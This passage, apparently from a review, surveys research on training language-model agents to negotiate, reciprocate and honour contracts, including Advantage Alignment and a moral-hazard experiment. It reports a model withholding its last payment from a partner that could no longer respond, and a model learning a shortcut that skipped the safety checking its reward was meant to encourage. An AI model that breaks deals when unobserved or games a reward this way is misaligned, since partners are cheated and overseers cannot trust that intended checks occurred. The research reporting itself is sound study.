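No published experiment appears to have trained language models on rewards that depend on contracts they negotiated and then measured whether they kept those contracts. Several studies train models only to bargain. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters learned to take more than twice the share of the surplus that much larger models took. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models to hold out for the terms that matter most. In job negotiations, the share of agreements that gave the worker its preferred workplace rose from 39% to about 70%. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) notes that the opponent changes during learning, a difficulty familiar from contract training in general.

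Such training would probably make breaches more common if it continued while the agents carried out the deal. GPT-5.6 Sol earned more as a customer by withholding the last payment from a partner that could no longer respond. Reinforcement learning on that payoff would make it withhold payment more often.

Longer dealings offer more hope, because an agent can learn to reciprocate. Piche and colleagues trained language models with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action at step $t$ in proportion to its own advantage $A^1_t$. The new method uses

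$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If agent 1 has recently done well, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that benefit the partner. If it has done badly, training favours actions that harm the partner. The trained models cooperated with one another and punished greedy players. When the researchers froze one and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. The agents could exchange messages in one of the games, but they signed nothing.

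Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, comes closer to a contract by giving each agent a fixed share of a team's reward. An agent can earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own. Or it can pay a cost $k$ to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe, and warn the partner. Success is worth 1 to the two agents together, so with a share $\alpha$, warning pays if

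$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

When information costs 0.1, an agent needs a share of more than 45% to benefit from paying for it. Without any training on the game, GPT-5.6 Sol switched choices within 0.013 of the predicted share on average. Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly but still paid for the information in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff.

Malenfant then used an automatic method to improve the models' instructions by trial and error, without changing their parameters. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which it paid for information fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the unsafe option was always the one that looked most valuable. When Malenfant reversed this pattern, success fell to zero. The arrangement rewarded the right final choice, and the model learned to make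 that choice without the checking the arrangement was meant to encourage.
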